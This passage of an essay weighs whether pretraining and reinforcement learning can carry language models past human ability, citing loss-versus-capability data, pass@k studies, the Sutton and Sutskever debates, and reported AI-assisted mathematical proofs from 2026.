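But the models that produced the mathematical results had also been through RL, so we can't tell from the figures how much of the ability came from prediction. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raised a version of this problem in December 2026, when he replied with Anthropic's own loss curve to Pachocki's proposal that AI companies use loss to set common limits on how far they advance. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), Kaplan objected that loss doesn't measure the gains from RL, that developers can change the loss figure by changing how they train or test a model, and that a limit on loss would push them towards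 more RL, which could be more dangerous.

Kaplan's comparisons of OpenAI's models, which oaoage reproduces, separate the two influences better than the trend over time does:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Like o3, the reasoning model o1 improved on GPT-4o with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5, which is not a reasoning model, has a lower loss than GPT-4o and scores ten points higher. This suggests that better prediction also helps, though the two models may differ in other ways. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, but scored 130, 133 and 140.

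Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much of the progress in models with public weights came from better prediction. It took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and predicted each one's capability score from its base model's log-perplexity and its release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open models improved by 13.3. About half of the progress (52%, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%) therefore came from something other than better prediction. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' private models. The result also doesn't show that prediction alone would have produced the other half, because all 19 models had reasoning training, and a better base model may benefit more from that training.

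The timing of past progress supports this too. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index, which combines many tests of ability, began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and RL became more important. OpenAI's pretraining loss was nearly flat then, but Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-4o divides text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and that the loss figures may not correct for this. If the newer tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, so the flat loss could hide some real improvement.

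None of these comparisons isolates what a base model can do. Among models with no RL, those with lower perplexity tend to score better on multiple-choice tests, even when the models differ in size, but those tests cover only what people already know. To test Pachocki's view directly, researchers could apply the same RL to base models with different losses and compare their results on problems no human has solved.

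## What does reinforcement learning add, and has the combination passed human level?

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for its results, so the first premise of the imitation cap, that training rewards matching human text, doesn't apply to it. For example, a proof checker accepts any valid proof, even one that no mathematician could have found.

### Attempt, score, adjust

RL repeats a short loop. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) examines each part of it. The model writes several attempts at a problem. A program scores each attempt, for example 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The training program then adjusts the weights so that high-scoring attempts become more probable. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, which keeps the trained model's language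 from degenerating.

One common method, GRPO, compares each attempt with the others in its group. If attempt i has score r, the size and direction of the adjustment depend on

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

where r̄ is the group's average score and σ is the standard deviation of its scores. Suppose two of eight attempts are correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. If all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

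In RL, a model may take thousands of steps before it gets a score, and the simplest version applies that one score to every step, good or bad. *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (Patel, 2025) estimates that the model learns roughly one bit per attempt, even when the attempt is tens of thousands of tokens long, whereas pretraining gives feedback on every token. RL is therefore a slow way to learn, and it works on language models largely because pretraining has already made some attempts succeed.

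People still influence the outcome, since they choose the problems and write the checks.

### The precedent from Go

AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that Amodei mentioned to Fridman, shows how much the training target can matter. Silver and colleagues (2017) report in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* that the program started from random play and learned only from games against itself, about 4.9 million in three days. Before each move it searched ahead, and training pushed its network towards choosing the moves selected by the search and predicting who would win.

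For comparison, the team trained a network of the same design to predict the moves in human experts' games. This network predicted professionals' moves better, but the self-play program was beating it within 24 hours. After 72 hours, the self-play program won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players.

The comparison clearly separates imitation from ability, because the better imitator was the weaker player. However, Go has two advantages that most intellectual work lacks. The rules always determine a winner, and an opponent of equal strength is always available, so the program never gets stuck losing every game. A language model, by contrast, may fail every attempt at a very hard problem.

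### Does RL create ability or make it reliable?

Researchers disagree about whether RL teaches language models to solve new problems or only makes them solve familiar ones more consistently. They usually test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct.

Suppose a test has two problems, and a base model solves each in 1% of its attempts. After RL, the model solves the first problem in 60% of its attempts and never solves the second. With one attempt at each problem, the RL model averages 30% and the base model 1%. With 256 attempts, the base model has a 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶ chance of solving each problem, or 92%. The RL model is practically certain to solve the first but can't solve the second, so it averages 50%. The base model overtakes it at about 70 attempts. The RL model is better for a user who wants one answer, even though it can solve fewer of the problems.

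*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. In another experiment, pass@1 rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training while pass@256 fell. The base models could solve nearly all the problems that the RL models solved.

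A model given hundreds of attempts could guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind answers to the hardest problems. On one test, the base model had solved 25 problems that it usually got wrong, and for 24 of them at least one of its solutions was sound. They concluded that the base model was an upper bound for the RL methods of the time, but left open whether much more RL would change this.

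Later work has found the same trade-off. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that RL raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points but lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. That drop is equivalent to one problem on a 30-question test, which is too small to be persuasive by itself.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) offers a proof that the trade-off is unavoidable under certain conditions. In Liu's mathematical model, a language model chooses among a fixed set of strategies, and RL moves probability towards those that succeed most often on average. If each strategy is the only one that can solve some problem, any gain in pass@1 makes at least one problem harder to solve, because the probabilities must still add up to one. But if one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, the language model can switch to it without losing anything.

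Liu concludes that RL "cannot widen the reasoning frontier", but this depends largely on assuming a fixed set of strategies. The theorem describes how RL redistributes probability among strategies a model can already use, so it doesn't establish whether training sometimes produces a new one.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that it can. The researchers adapted puzzles from an old computer game about building factories that sort robots, and invented a programming language for them so that no model could have seen solutions in its training data. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights solved none of the puzzles in one family, even with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary RL also failed, because every attempt scored zero.

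The team then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. The model began to improve but soon stalled, with almost no complete solutions. When the team went back to rewarding only complete solutions, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 training steps and then rose sharply. The final model solved 100% of the test puzzles. In separate tests on simulating bouncing balls, RL-trained models did fairly well on harder versions of familiar problems and on new combinations of skills, but they remained weak on problems that required an unconventional idea.

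Other experiments also succeed by giving the model a way to start earning reward. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) added easier problems to the training set, and the model gradually learned a harder task that it could not solve at all before. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points across five models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. The method included a teacher model's worked solutions to a few problems at the edge of each model's ability, so the result doesn't show what RL can do alone. Yue and colleagues had already found that learning from a stronger model's solutions widens the range of problems a model can solve.

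Clay and colleagues reconcile much of this with a simple task, in which they rewarded models for producing a particular line from a film. When only the exact line earned a reward, a model that already produced it about 3.5% of the time learned to do so reliably, but one that started at about 0.5% never did. They argue that all-or-nothing scoring causes this barrier, and that a model can learn to do things it almost never did before from a graded score.

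Together, the experiments suggest that when scoring is all-or-nothing, RL mostly makes a model more reliable at what it can already do, and that RL can create new ability when training gives partial credit or builds up from easier problems to hard ones. All the experiments used fairly small models, so they are weaker evidence about the systems that leading companies train.

The distinction also matters less for long tasks than it may seem. If a proof takes 100 steps and a model gets each step right 90% of the time, it will complete the proof in about one attempt in 38,000. If RL raises its reliability to 99.9% per step, it will succeed about 90% of the time. Even if the ability was in the base model all along, hardly anyone could have used it before RL. And even if the base model sets an upper bound on what RL can achieve, that bound need not be at the human level.

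### Sutton's objection

Richard Sutton thinks language models are the wrong place to start. In Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he argued that a model trained on text learns what a person would say, while real knowledge is about what will happen. Someone who acts in the world can learn by comparing predictions with outcomes, but a language model in conversation gets no such correction. "There's no ground truth," Sutton said, arguing that without a goal there is no right thing to say.

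Patel replied that pretraining might still be a good starting point, because it lets a model get some answers right and then learn from experience. Sutton rejected this because he saw prior knowledge as a first guess at the truth, which makes no sense in a system that has no definition of truth. He also expected methods that rely on human knowledge to eventually lose to methods that learn from experience, as had happened before in AI.

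When Patel brought up the models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton agreed that mathematics was different, because a model can have the goal of finding a proof. This exception is large because it covers any task with a verifiable reward. His objection is therefore strongest against pretraining alone and against learning about the physical world.

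Patel published a longer response that October, in which he called imitation a form of RL where each attempt is one token long and the reward depends on how well the model predicted that token. He conceded that this reward measures what a human was likely to write rather than what is true. His more important claim was that imitation makes the later learning possible. Nobody knew how to train a model from scratch by RL to solve olympiad problems or build working applications, but developers had done it starting from pretrained models.

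He compared human text to fossil fuels, an analogy he took from Sutskever. Fossil fuels will run out, but people could not have got from water wheels to solar panels without them. Similarly, the original AlphaGo learned from human games and still became superhuman at Go. AlphaZero, a later program that learned without human games, was better but used much more computing power.

Patel makes the stronger case on whether imitation can be a useful first step. Sutton may still be right about what will eventually work best, and Patel expects he is. Patel also accepts that Sutton identified real gaps in language models, including that they don't keep learning while people use them. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, an online commentary, is harsher, calling Sutton's description of language models deeply confused.

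Sutskever raised a different problem in November 2025, when he said in Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He described a model that does very well on difficult tests but introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second. In 2023 he had argued that a good enough predictor could extrapolate to people wiser than any who exist.

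Sutskever compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. Patel agreed that a second student, who does very well after only 100 hours of practice, would probably have the better career. Sutskever suspected that companies make models more like the first student by designing RL tasks to resemble the tests they want to do well on. If he is right, RL could take models past the best humans at whatever developers can score while leaving them mediocre at related tasks.

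### The mathematics of autumn 2026

In 2023 Amodei said that a model could not quite prove the prime number theorem yet. That theorem, proved in 1896, gives an estimate of how many primes lie below any number. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, would put a much tighter limit on the estimate's error.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis "working with Claude" (quoted in Yates, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, 2026). According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge started the search with an easier version of the question, then steered it to a setting where he hoped to combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

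The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several checking programs. People can't yet read the proof in the ordinary sense. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, notes that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran past 250,000 pages.

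The proof meets the most generous of the three standards because it goes beyond everything humans had worked out. Any new theorem does that, even one in a doctoral thesis, but mathematicians had failed to solve this problem for 167 years. The proof also answers the suspicion that AI succeeds only on famous problems that happen to suit it. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's point that people had named this problem in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. But Alpöge steered the work, so the result shows what a strong mathematician and Claude can do together. It doesn't establish that Claude alone is better than the best mathematician.

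Credit for a second result is harder to divide. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, noted that only hours earlier the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had described the progress he and Alpöge had made. Their work built on a programme that two other mathematicians had started. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger solution. OpenAI's result also goes beyond what humans had worked out, but people were already close.

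These results meet Patel's 2023 challenge to Amodei that models had made no discoveries. They don't refute Sutton or Sutskever, because Sutton exempted mathematics, and developers can score an almost unlimited amount of practice in that field.

### Work that nobody can check automatically

Lean can check a proof, but it can't judge how clearly the proof is explained. Romero quotes Alpöge himself calling the 250,000-page version an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians routinely explain proofs to colleagues, so on this task the version falls below even a typical mathematics paper. The proof itself may be part of the reason, since an argument of 17 million lines might have no short explanation.

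A year earlier, Sutskever had described a wider gap, telling Patel that the economic impact of models seemed to be "dramatically behind" their test scores. That comparison doesn't use any of the three human standards, and slow adoption by companies could explain part of the gap. But most paid work isn't scored automatically, so one would expect this gap if RL mainly improves what developers can check.
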